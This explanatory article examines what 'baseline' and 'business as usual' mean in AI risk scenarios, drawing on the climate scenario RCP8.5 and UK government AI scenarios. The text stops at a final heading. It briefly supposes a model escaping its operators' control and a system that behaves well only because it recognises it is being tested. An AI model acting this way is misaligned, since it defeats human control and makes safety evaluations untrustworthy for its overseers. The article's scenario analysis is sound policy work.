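# Business-as-usual and no-intervention baselines in advanced AI scenarios

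## What a baseline scenario is and what the word can mean

A baseline scenario is a description of the future to which other descriptions are compared. Budget offices, central banks and climate scientists use baselines to estimate a policy's effects. They describe the world without the policy, then with it, and attribute the difference to the policy. Writers on advanced AI make the same comparison, though they often call the baseline the "default", the "status quo" or the "current trajectory". Many of them believe that this default ends in catastrophe and that governments therefore have to act soon. How far that conclusion follows depends on what the default includes, especially whether it includes new laws, public anger, reactions to accidents and caution by AI companies.

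### Scenarios, forecasts and the need for a baseline

Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, defines a scenario as a combination of parameters, each with a particular value, often with a story attached. A parameter is an uncertain feature of the world that bears on a decision. One example is the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Three possible dates for AGI and three degrees of difficulty in making it safe yield nine scenarios. Kilian and colleagues, whose work the group reviews, listed 14 parameters with more than 15 million possible combinations, then used an expert survey and a computer to narrow them to four scenarios.

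A forecast gives the probability of an event. A scenario doesn't have to, and it can be useful even if it is unlikely, just as a fire drill is useful in a building that will probably never burn. Convergence Analysis recommends scenarios for AI partly because forecasts about AI have done poorly. In a 2019 tournament of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, the site's predictions only narrowly beat chance. A scenario can also be turned into a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if a stated assumption holds, such as "if governments pass no new laws, the chance of disaster is one in two."

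Analysts need a baseline because they cannot observe the same decade both with and without a policy. *Scenarios*, Cointe's chapter on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, describes how climate modellers deal with this problem. They start from a storyline about population and economic growth that contains no climate policy. Then they add a policy, usually a carbon price, strong enough to cut emissions as far as needed, and leave the rest of the storyline unchanged. Because only the policy differs, they can work out its costs and effects, even if the starting storyline is unlikely.

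### Five meanings of "baseline"

In the climate work that Cointe describes, the baseline is a no-intervention scenario, which assumes no new policy on the problem studied, whether or not its authors expect that. All the scenarios in the IPCC's sets of 1992 and 2000 were of this type, and people commonly called them "business as usual". Cointe points out that the phrase is misleading when it refers to a single scenario, since the world could develop in many ways without further climate policy. In the current IPCC framework, the no-policy cases span a very wide range, from about 6 to 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating in 2100. Scenario experts insist that any of them can serve as a baseline and that none is more likely than the others. Users often took one high-emission scenario from the 1992 set as their baseline, despite explicit advice to use the whole range, and a similar dispute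 arose over RCP8.5, a later high-emissions scenario.

A current-policy scenario keeps the policies now in force and adds none. When first written, it may look identical to a no-intervention scenario. The two diverge as legislatures pass laws, because a current-policy scenario has to include each new law at its next revision, while a ten-year-old no-intervention scenario can remain unchanged. The first substantial AI laws are recent, so the two can differ significantly within a few years.

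In everyday speech, a baseline is often a most likely forecast, meaning the path its author thinks most probable, including the expected reactions of governments, companies and the public. An author who expects a licensing law in 2028 would include it. People who call a baseline "unrealistic" are usually judging it as a most likely forecast, but their objection doesn't apply if the author meant a no-intervention scenario.

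Planners also choose scenarios for their severity. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to prepare for AI futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those for which preparation is inadequate. They compare these futures to a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11, 2001, which call for thorough plans even if officials think them improbable. These are high-end scenarios, which come from the severe end of the plausible range and are used to test plans or models. A high-end scenario becomes a baseline in the misleading sense when a reader sees it without the planner's reason for choosing it.

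Finally, a baseline can be a small set of reference scenarios that several bodies agree to share so that their results are compatible. The IPCC's framework combines five storylines with seven levels of heating, and eight of the combinations served as reference scenarios for the physical-science volume of its latest assessment. A crop modeller and a flood modeller who use the same set can compare results without first having to agree on population growth. But wide use makes a scenario familiar, and people can easily mistake a familiar scenario for a probable one. Cointe writes that scenarios often circulate without their assumptions and limitations.

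A single AI scenario can mix several of these meanings. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held in December 2025, where its staff and outside experts worked through two futures, "baseline diffusion" and "runaway diffusion". In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years. The organisers took that pace from the heads of leading AI companies, knowing that it was much faster than the median economic forecast, so the "baseline" is a high-end scenario for technology. It is a current-policy scenario for taxes, spending and interest rates, because existing frameworks stay in place. Yet it also includes many new restrictions on AI, strong job protection, public scepticism and a loss of faith among investors in 2027. Barhoumi and colleagues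 rightly warn elsewhere in the note that there is no single "baseline" AI future for policymakers to assume, and that warning applies to the scenario they call "baseline" too.

### Two opposite uses of "business as usual"

The phrase "business as usual" is more confusing in AI than in climate research, because it can refer to either the mildest scenario or the most dangerous one.

The mild use appears in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article for the IMF's magazine. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, sets out three scenarios. In the one he labels "traditional, business as usual", AI automates some mental work, and the workers it displaces move into new jobs that are on average more productive. He gives the label "baseline" to a different scenario, in which AI can do all human work within 20 years. In the third, which he labels "aggressive",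 AI can do so within five years. Korinek gives each scenario a probability above 10% and does not call any the expected path.

"Business as usual" and "baseline" name different scenarios in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which simulates both in an economic model. Under "business as usual", automation advances by 1% a year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise roughly in step with the returns to capital. In the "baseline" AGI scenario, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before full automation, and output growth eventually reaches 18% a year, about nine times the business-as-usual rate. The scenarios do not differ in policy. Korinek mentions regulation and society's choices only among the caveats, as things that might slow AGI's arrival in the economy or keep people in jobs such as judge or priest.

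*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is the clearest case of the opposite use. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for an international halt to frontier AI development. They write that "the default trajectory has a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction". On that trajectory, companies keep building stronger systems until they reach superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, likewise describes the current trajectory as an unchecked race. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that the world is on track for "this really scary status quo". None of the three uses the exact words "business as usual" in these passages, but each is describing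 the race that follows if people carry on as they are.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses both ideas. Alexander uses "business-as-usual" in Korinek's mild sense and says it is not one of the options. He thinks the world is on track for a poorly controlled intelligence explosion, in which AI that does AI research makes capabilities grow very rapidly. He concedes that his argument would fail if AI were only going to bring a few clever inventions in the 2040s. His disagreement with someone who expects ordinary change is therefore mostly about technology, and evidence about legislation would not settle it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* also rejects the mild sense, but on the more modest ground that wide adoption of existing AI would be enough to change work and culture.

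Even in the race sense, "default" need not mean "most likely". Barnett and Scher sort the future into four scenarios. The closest to today is "Light-Touch", in which, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts it, the government mostly leaves "AI companies to act as they see fit". They mark this scenario as the default in a table of advantages, because it is easy to implement. They also call it untenable, and expect governments to get more involved as AI gains military and economic weight. One of the likelier variations they name is a national project in which the US government races to superintelligence. They therefore use "default" for the current situation, even though they expect a good deal of government action in later years, some of which they think would make matters worse.

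### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how two different figures can both be right. Suppose that society's response to advanced AI will be absent, partial or strong, and that an analyst has assigned a probability to each response and estimated the chance of disaster under each.

| Response | Probability of this response | Chance of disaster if it occurs | Contribution to the total |
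|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.2 | 50% | 10 percentage points |
| Partial | 0.5 | 20% | 10 percentage points |
| Strong | 0.3 | 5% | 1.5 percentage points |

The no-intervention figure is 50%. It answers the question "how dangerous is AI if nobody responds?" To answer "how likely is disaster?", the analyst multiplies each chance of disaster by the probability of its row and adds up:

0.2 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 21.5%

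This is the unconditional forecast, the average of all three cases, weighted by their probabilities. The most likely single path, a partial response, gives a third figure, 20%. The analyst can publish all three figures without contradiction. The only error would be to present the 50% in the top row as the overall chance of disaster.

The choice of figure also changes how much a policy appears to achieve. Compared with the no-intervention baseline, a strong response cuts the risk by 45 percentage points. If a campaigner could guarantee a strong response, the risk would fall from today's 21.5% to 5%, or by 16.5 points. This reduction is a little over a third of the first one because a strong or partial response was already fairly likely without the campaign.

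Two analysts can agree on every chance of disaster in the table and still disagree about the total, because they disagree about the politics that determine how likely each response is. If an absent response has a probability of 0.6, a partial one 0.3 and a strong one 0.1, the unconditional forecast rises to 36.5%. Readers can't see the source of the disagreement from the total alone, which is one reason Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask conditional questions. They observe that a decision-maker learns little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a given action would change that chance.

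The top row covers worlds in which nobody responds, and those worlds may be unusual in other ways. For example, nobody may respond because AI has given little cause for alarm, in which case the technology may be safer than average. To estimate what a policy would accomplish, an analyst needs the chance of disaster in the actual world with the response removed, which can differ from the chance in worlds where nobody would have responded anyway.

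### Four kinds of societal response

The table lists three strengths of response, but the term "response" covers at least four kinds: regulation, public backlash, reactions to incidents, and lab restraint, which is an AI company's own decision to delay, limit or withhold a model. Legislators and agencies regulate, while backlash comes from voters, workers and customers. An incident, such as a large cyberattack or a model that escapes its operators' control, can prompt any of these groups to act, usually faster than they otherwise would. A company can restrain itself without a law or a vote, and it can reverse that decision just as easily.

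Because the actors differ, an author can include one response and omit another without inconsistency. In the IMF's "runaway diffusion" scenario, AI is at the centre of public debate and people are concerned about it, but there is almost no regulation and nobody takes strong steps to slow AI. In "Plan A", the future that Alexander's essay introduces, several alarming incidents convince the US government that it is losing control of events, and this leads it to negotiate joint rules with China. A scenario without the incidents would need some other reason for the government to change course.

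Lab restraint and regulation can vary independently, as companies' own statements show. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers who say they cannot safely slow the race alone and want governments to impose restraint. On their account, a scenario could coherently combine little lab restraint with strong regulation. A scenario could also combine lab restraint with weak regulation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in the article, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, while the company said it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require.

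The target of a response also matters. The restrictions in the IMF's "baseline diffusion" scenario slow the spread of AI through offices, factories and banks, but the technology still reaches expert level on the same date as in the runaway scenario. That design is reasonable for a study of wages, although it includes almost no intervention relevant to the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system inside a laboratory.

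### Responses that authors omit, discount or do not expect

When no law or protest prevents a scenario's bad ending, there are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different reply. The author may have left such responses out to see what happens without them, included them and judged them ineffective, or predicted that they will not come.

Leaving government action out of a scenario is a choice of method. Participants at the IMF workshop spent one session, "Status Quo", assuming that governments would change nothing, and the next, "Governments Respond", discussing the policies they thought likely or important. They could learn from the first assumption without believing it. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, leaves out government action in a single sentence, stating that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had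 not acted decisively. The group calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", so it is not forecasting either that the governments will act or that they won't.

A judgement that government responses will be ineffective is a substantive claim about the world, but it does not assume that governments will do nothing. Astral Codex Ten claims that if AI went from ordinary to superintelligent within a year or two, even a nimble and competent government would struggle to react in time. Barnett and Scher expect more government involvement but still rate a US national project as carrying a high risk of loss of control. A forecast that governments will not respond at all should give reasons, such as industry lobbying, rivalry with China or voters who care more about other things.

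The invented table shows that these positions are easy to confuse because they can produce similar figures. An author who omits the response reports the top row, 50%. Another keeps the original probabilities but thinks that responses barely work, and puts the chance of disaster at 45% after a partial response and 40% after a strong one, for a total of 44.5%. A third accepts that responses work as well as the table says but expects none, with probabilities of 0.9 for no response, 0.08 for a partial one and 0.02 for a strong one, and gets 46.7%. A wave of new AI laws would be strong evidence against the forecast that no response will come. It would not refute the claim that responses barely work unless someone showed that the laws reduced the danger. It would not affect the 50% figure, which describes a world without such laws.

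## How a high-emissions climate scenario came to be called business as usual

RCP8.5 is a climate scenario with very high emissions. Its developers published it in 2011 as a no-intervention scenario from the upper end of the range, but over the next decade many scientists, officials and journalists called it "business as usual". In 2026 a group led by Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch modeller who had helped coordinate the original work, dropped it as implausible. The argument over the label resembles the current one over AI "defaults", but climate researchers can compare their scenario with fifteen years of measured emissions.

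### What the scenario assumed

Around 2010, climate modellers needed a small, shared set of emissions scenarios, because a full climate model takes so much computing time that each team can run only a few scenarios. Researchers chose four to represent the published literature and named them representative concentration pathways, or RCPs. The number in each name (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5) is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that some people mistake these numbers for degrees. For RCP8.5, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report of 2013 gave a best estimate of 4.3°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C.

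RCP8.5 describes a world with no climate policy and a fast-growing population. Annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. When oil reserves run out later in the century, industry turns coal into fuel for vehicles.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) that continued growth in fossil fuels did not seem far-fetched when the scenario came out. Emissions had risen by 30% in ten years, clean energy was expensive and electric cars hardly existed. Skeptical Science's *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios* warns against judging the scenario in hindsight, because many researchers at the time expected about 4°C of warming under the policies then in force. Nine of the ten climate scientists the Associated Press interviewed for *FACT FOCUS* (2026) said that RCP8.5 had been unlikely but still plausible at the start. They said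 this fifteen years later, during a political row, so their answers are weaker evidence than the emissions figures of the time, but are consistent with them.

RCP8.5 came from about the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines in the literature, so roughly nine in ten of those baselines were milder. The mildest had total carbon dioxide emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, even without any climate policy, because they were based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology.

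Nobody attached a probability to RCP8.5, though Van Vuuren calls it a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". The 90th percentile is a rank within the published literature, so it does not mean a one-in-ten chance. A modelling team can add ten variants of one story to the literature without making the story any likelier. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* compares RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, with a set of probabilistic emissions projections, in which the chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5's emissions in 2100 is well below 1%. That figure comes from a later decade and concerns the emissions people expect, so it doesn't show how likely RCP8.5 looked in 2011, or how likely it would be in a world with no climate policy.

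### How the label spread

In *Prof Detlef van Vuuren*, a 2026 Carbon Brief interview, van Vuuren describes the production of shared climate scenarios as a relay. Demographers project population, energy and land-use modellers turn the projection into emissions, climate modellers turn emissions into temperature and rainfall, and specialists in crops, health or flooding estimate the damage. Each team needs only the numbers from the team before it. A biologist studying where a frog species will survive needs a map of temperatures, but doesn't need to read about energy assumptions such as factories that make petrol from coal.

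Hausfather and colleagues blame the label partly on a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The limited choice of scenarios probably contributed as well. RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 were "stabilisation" scenarios, and RCP2.6 was a path to limiting warming to 2°C, so RCP8.5 was the obvious choice for researchers who wanted a world without climate policy to compare with a world that had it.

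Three published papers show how much the meaning of "business as usual" varied. *Future effects of climate and land-use change on terrestrial vertebrate community diversity* (2018) notes that others had called RCP8.5 business as usual, and adds that it most closely matched recent emissions. In *How will air quality effects on human health, crops and ecosystems change* (2020), the term means continued reliance on fossil fuels and no specific policies to limit emissions. In *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors* (2021), a study of South Korea, it means that current emissions continue. The first paper compares RCP8.5 with past emissions, while the second makes an assumption about future policy. If emissions stayed at their current level, they would fall far short of those in RCP8.5, which triple.

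The South Korean study also shows how the business-as-usual label can exaggerate the effect of policy. It compares damage under RCP8.5, with 4.8°C of warming, to damage under RCP4.5, with 2.8°C, and presents the comparison as a way to predict that effect. This attributes the whole two-degree difference to policy, although some no-policy baselines had emissions near RCP4.5.

The IPCC's share of the blame is disputed. The summary of its Fifth Assessment Report placed scenarios without additional efforts to limit emissions in a range from RCP6.0 to RCP8.5, so RCP8.5 was the top of the range. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, adds that the most recent IPCC report had suggested dropping the phrase "business as usual". But most users encountered the four pathways in the 2013 report. Its best-known maps, which circulated more widely than the correct range given in the text, showed only RCP2.6 and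 RCP8.5, side by side. Someone who looked only at those maps would see one world with strong climate policy and one without it, and could easily take the second for the default.

### The dispute from 2017 to 2022

In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi made the early case against RCP8.5 by questioning its coal use. As McSweeney and colleagues report, they argued that the scenario's "return to coal" would require an unprecedented fivefold increase in use, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". They also questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal. This second argument is less decisive, because reserves include only known deposits that companies can extract with current technology at current prices, while resources also include undiscovered deposits and those too costly to mine today. Even in the highest of the scenarios that replaced RCP8.5, the world burns considerably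 more fossil fuel than estimated reserves, though considerably less than estimated resources. The trend in coal use was the better argument, since use levelled off in the 2010s and RCP8.5 assumed it would climb for the rest of the century.

In 2019 Ritchie and Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, wrote that 3°C of warming was now "business as usual". The phrase had meant a world without climate policy, but they used it for the path the world was then on. PCIC's *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), a brief from a Canadian climate research centre, uses it in the same sense, to mean the climate to expect under current policies with no significant further action. RCP8.5 fits that definition only if the policies adopted so far have had no effect.

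Hausfather and Glen Peters then brought the argument to a wide audience with a January 2020 comment in *Nature*. They asked researchers, communicators and policymakers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, though they did not ask anyone to stop studying high emissions. They worried that overstating the danger would make the problem look unsolvable and lead to poor planning.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their institute, Woodwell Climate, set out the argument in *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*. Total emissions since 2005 had come within 1% of RCP8.5's total, and the three researchers found that the scenario was also the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. They said most decisions about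 flood defences or insurance look ahead only a few decades, so coal use in 2090 hardly matters for those decisions. "Indeed, if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it," they concluded. Hausfather and Peters replied in the same journal that RCP8.5 was a problematic guide to near-term emissions, and Schwalm and colleagues answered that it was neither problematic nor misleading.

The 1% match is real, but it can't show whether the world has begun to leave RCP8.5, because a fifteen-year total responds slowly to changes in yearly emissions. Schwalm and colleagues themselves calculated that keeping pandemic restrictions in place through the end of 2020 would have lowered the total by less than 1%. Yearly emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and then flattened, and over the past decade they have tracked RCP4.5 more closely.

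They also wrote that not using RCP8.5 to describe those years "assumes a level of mitigation that did not occur". This presumes that only climate policy can bring emissions below RCP8.5, but most of the published no-policy baselines were below it. Their argument about time horizons was stronger. Disagreement over coal use in 2090 matters little to an engineer planning for 2045, who may reasonably want to plan against a severe scenario regardless of its label.

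Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, thought little was at stake in the 2020 comment. He proposed judging a scientific criticism by how much rewriting it would require, from a sentence or two to every paper from scratch. If people simply stopped saying "business as usual", that was "fine with me, but just not very substantive". He is largely right about physical climate science, because a model's response to 8.5 watts per square metre is the same whatever the scenario is called. But some studies report the benefit of climate policy as the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5. That difference measures the benefit only if RCP8.5 is what would happen without the policy, so changing a sentence or two would not be enough to correct these studies.

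Pielke, a political scientist who writes the newsletter *The Honest Broker*, thinks the problem is far more serious. In a 2021 essay, he and Ritchie called the continuing misuse of such scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity so far. They criticized a research system that kept producing studies based on an outdated scenario. Some of the delay came from the time modelling takes. In the previous round of modelling, five years passed between the scenario data of 2015 and the final climate-model runs of 2020, so some of the projected years were already over when impact researchers received the results. That does not explain why a paper published in 2021 still equated RCP8.5 with current emissions.

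Pielke's record shows how hard it is to judge a baseline in advance. In 2008 he and two co-authors made the opposite criticism of the baselines then in use. They argued that modellers assumed far too much "spontaneous" decarbonisation, meaning a shift to cleaner energy without any policy, and called this "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst".

In 2022, the IPCC stated in the mitigation volume of its Sixth Assessment Report that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 do not represent a typical business-as-usual projection and are useful only as high-end, high-risk scenarios. It also said that emissions that high had become considerably less likely but could not be ruled out.

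### The scenarios of 2026

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues went further in April 2026. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, they set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling and judged the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions. In the Carbon Brief interview, van Vuuren adds that the world has followed a medium path for fifteen years, so even if emissions now began to grow as fast as in RCP8.5, they would stay below that scenario's levels.

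The group uses "plausible" to mean that a scenario has a non-negligible likelihood, and it admits that this is a subjective judgement. It gives no probabilities for the seven scenarios because the methods for estimating them require choices that researchers disagree about, but it expects the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between.

"Medium" is a current-policy scenario based on the climate policies of 2025. It excludes national pledges not yet backed by policy, and the group warns against considering it "most likely". In the "High" scenario, governments abandon their existing policies. Nationalism revives, countries put security and competitiveness first, local opposition blocks wind farms, and material shortages end the fall in the price of solar panels and batteries. After RCP8.5 came to be called business as usual, the group stated in the design document that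 High is neither "business-as-usual" nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

Preliminary calculations put warming in 2100 at about 2.8°C in the Medium scenario and 3.3°C in the High scenario. The group released the final emissions data on 1 September 2026. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the data through a simple climate model and got 2.9°C for Medium and 3.3°C for High. Modelling centres had only begun the full simulations by then, so these figures may still change.

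| Scenario | Climate policy in it | Purpose | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 (2011) | None | Upper end of the no-policy baselines | About 4.5°C |
| Average no-policy baseline | None | A summary of many scenarios, not one that anybody designed | About 3.5°C |
| High (2026) | Existing policies rolled back | Emissions as high as plausible | 3.3°C |
| Medium (2026) | Policies of 2025 kept, none added | Benchmark for new policies | 2.9°C |

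The new set contains no scenario without climate policy. Each scenario starts from existing policies and assumes that governments keep, strengthen or weaken them. This removes the temptation to treat a world that never had climate policy as the real one. However, researchers who want to know what all climate policy has achieved since the 1990s will need a comparison from outside the set.

All seven scenarios deliberately leave out the harm that climate change does to farms, economies and people, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that harm and would count it twice if it were already included. The group acknowledges that this omission matters most in High, where the harm would be greatest and people would have the most reason to react. In a companion scenario, "High-to-Low", emissions follow High until the middle of the century and then fall to net zero by 2100. The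 group says this fall could come from policy "based on observed impacts". High-to-Low is similar to an AI scenario in which an incident leads a government to change its policy.

### Progress of 1.7°C or 0.7°C

In May Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much the world has achieved, using the preliminary figure of 2.8°C for current policies. Measured from RCP8.5, expected warming in 2100 has fallen by

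4.5°C − 2.8°C = 1.7°C.

Measured from the average no-policy baseline, it has fallen by

3.5°C − 2.8°C = 0.7°C.

They prefer the second figure. Changing the baseline removes nearly three-fifths of the apparent progress. That part never happened, because the world was not heading toward RCP8.5.

The figures are rough. In Hausfather's September runs, RCP8.5 reaches 4.9°C, which would widen the larger gap to 2.0°C, while the new 2.9°C figure for Medium would narrow the smaller gap to 0.6°C. Hausfather still gives about 0.7°C out of 1.7°C. Older estimates support an average baseline near 3.5°C. Before the 2015 Paris climate agreement, the International Energy Agency put baseline warming at 3.5°C and the research group Climate Action Tracker put it at 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's estimate under actual policies has since fallen from 3.6°C to 2.6°C. But the two current-policy scenarios were written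 eleven years apart, so the drop also reflects whatever the group learned in between about costs and growth.

The calculation separates two mistakes that the phrase "business as usual" conflates. Anyone who treated RCP8.5 as a forecast in 2011 overestimated warming by 1.7°C compared with where current policies now lead. About 1.0°C of that came from mistaking the upper end of the no-policy baselines for their middle, and the other 0.7°C from leaving out the policies and cheaper technology that followed. Critics of AI scenarios usually object to omitted policy, which was the smaller mistake in the climate case. An AI scenario can also make the larger mistake by assuming unusually fast technical progress, and evidence about legislation would not reveal it. The calculation cannot be repeated for AI because there is no comparable database of no-policy AI scenarios to average.

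Even for climate, 0.7°C is only an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened since 2011 without climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues write that "we simply do not know the baseline". If a world without policy would have followed one of the mildest baselines, with emissions like RCP4.5's, then policy has achieved almost nothing, because Medium has roughly the emissions of RCP4.5's successor. If it would have followed RCP8.5, policy and technology account for the full 1.7°C. The average is a sensible guess between these, but it includes only the baselines that modellers chose to publish.

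Technology makes a no-policy baseline harder to define, because policy helped produce advances that a modeller might credit to engineers and markets alone. In the case of solar power, the US Department of Energy paid for research on cells in the 1970s, subsidies in Germany and Japan created a market for them in the 1990s and 2000s, and heavy Chinese investment then drove the price down. A baseline that includes today's solar prices therefore already includes the effects of decades of policy. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the 3.5°C average has this fault to some degree, because it comes from a 2022 database in which some scenarios reflect price falls since 2011. The true effect of policy and technology may therefore be somewhat larger than 0.7°C.

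The High scenario is about 0.4°C warmer than Medium, so abandoning today's policies would raise projected warming by less than the 0.7°C it has fallen so far. One reason is that a repeal cannot undo the progress already made. Solar panels would remain cheap, and Hausfather writes that a rollback would not bring back the coal use of RCP8.5. High also assumes slower technical progress from now on, so the 0.4°C does not reflect policy alone.

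Scientists differ in how much pride they take in the retirement of RCP8.5, but their views are compatible. Chris Smith, who worked on the new scenarios, says that it was not an implausible future in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". Van Vuuren is gloomier, pointing out that emissions kept rising along the medium path, that warming has almost reached 1.5°C, and that the Paris goals are much harder to meet than they were. The new scenarios also leave out the old lowest path. In their best case, warming passes 1.5°C in the middle of the century before it falls back.

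### The retirement in politics

Opponents of climate policy had criticised RCP8.5 long before the scientists dropped it. In 2023 Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's programme for a second Trump term, urged the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using it from the first day. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 on "gold-standard science" cited RCP8.5 as an example of the previous government's misleading use of science. The order described it as a worst case whose coal use exceeded recoverable reserves, and said scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. Hausfather and Peters had said much the same in *Nature*.

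In a social media post on 16 May 2026, Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its own projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues list the errors in the post. The IPCC, which he presumably meant, did not create RCP8.5, does not own it and had published no such admission. The April paper was by a separate group of modellers, who said the scenario's emissions were no longer plausible. Because RCP8.5 was never a forecast, their statement was not an admission that a forecast had failed.

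Newspapers and campaigners nevertheless repeated the charge. *The Australian* wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes much climate regulation, argued in *RCP8.5* that the scenario had "misinformed" numerous costly rules. This complaint is fairer than Trump's, and one could test it rule by rule. An agency would have overstated a regulation's benefit if it estimated that benefit with RCP8.5 as the expected future, but not if it used RCP8.5 to check whether a sea wall would hold in a bad case.

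Hausfather and colleagues replied that it was ironic for Trump to mock high-emissions scenarios while his administration rolls back climate policy and orders coal plants to stay open, because the High scenario describes such a rollback. They repeated their view from 2020 that the need to limit warming never depended on the alternative being 5°C. Van Vuuren stressed that retiring an emissions path doesn't rule out the temperatures people associated with it, because the climate may prove more sensitive than the central estimate. The upper end of Hausfather's range for High is 4.4°C in 2100, and the *cmip7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, the programme that oversees the modelling, also says that warming could still exceed 4°C by then. Van Vuuren said that High leads to about the same heating by 2150 as RCP8.5 did in 2100.

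Van Vuuren also rejected the word "wrong", comparing the scenario to planning a drive to Paris. A driver may want to know the arrival time in heavy traffic as well as the expected one, and considering the jam is sensible even if the roads turn out to be clear. This is a good defence of the people who designed RCP8.5 and the planners who tested dikes against it. It does not justify calling the scenario business as usual, because that presents the arrival time in heavy traffic as the expected one.

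## Official AI scenarios that leave government action out on purpose

Officials who want to know what a proposed AI law would achieve need a scenario without that law for comparison. The UK Government Office for Science has produced two sets of AI scenarios for this purpose, one written in 2023 and one published in June 2026. It left UK government action out of both and explained why. However, other governments, companies and voters still act in these scenarios, which limits what anyone can conclude from them about AI without regulation.

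### How officials test a policy against a scenario

The Government Office for Science "explicitly avoided" including policy interventions in its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) because policymakers have to test new ideas against different plausible futures. The office wrote the first set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published the final version in April 2025. With help from more than 70 experts, its staff settled on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, without selecting any for being likely.

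Officials test a policy by filling in a grid with one column per scenario. For each one, they ask what would make the policy easier or harder to deliver, whether people in 2030 would consider it a success, who would gain or lose, and what the government should change now.

Suppose officials propose requiring large AI companies to pass a safety test before releasing a powerful model. In the scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers combine several narrow tools into highly capable autonomous agents, so a rule aimed at large companies would miss the most dangerous systems. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a large company's system passes the agreed checks, but evaluators can't tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, so the rule might fail even though it covers the right company. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow, so there would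 be fewer dangerous models for the rule to catch. The officials might then extend the rule to anyone who adapts a model and add checks after release. They would learn much less if the scenarios already included a successful testing regime.

The exercise depends on a group of officials judging how the policy would fare. It can expose a weakness in the policy, but it can't measure how much harm the policy would prevent.

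Most of the experts thought that a good outcome would require government action, so the team also left out every scenario that was "largely benign or favourable". All five scenarios are therefore difficult by design. Citing their gloominess as evidence that AI will go badly without new laws would be circular, because the team started from that opinion. The team also wanted the scenarios to be "stretching", meaning that they should depart from what policymakers regard as business as usual, so they are partly high-end scenarios as well as no-intervention ones.

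The team rejected the no-intervention assumption as a forecast, calling it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030, but warned against overstating what any single government can do.

The scope of the exclusion is less clear, because in some passages the team leaves out "government interventions" and in others only those of the UK government. The stories fit the narrower version. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", other countries change their rules on automation and British industries ask for the same. In "Knife's Edge", governments and companies make some progress together on safety measures. The public also reacts in "AI Disrupts the Workforce", where job losses lead to protests and strikes, although strikes have little effect in industries that are already largely automated.

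### Whether readers remember the condition

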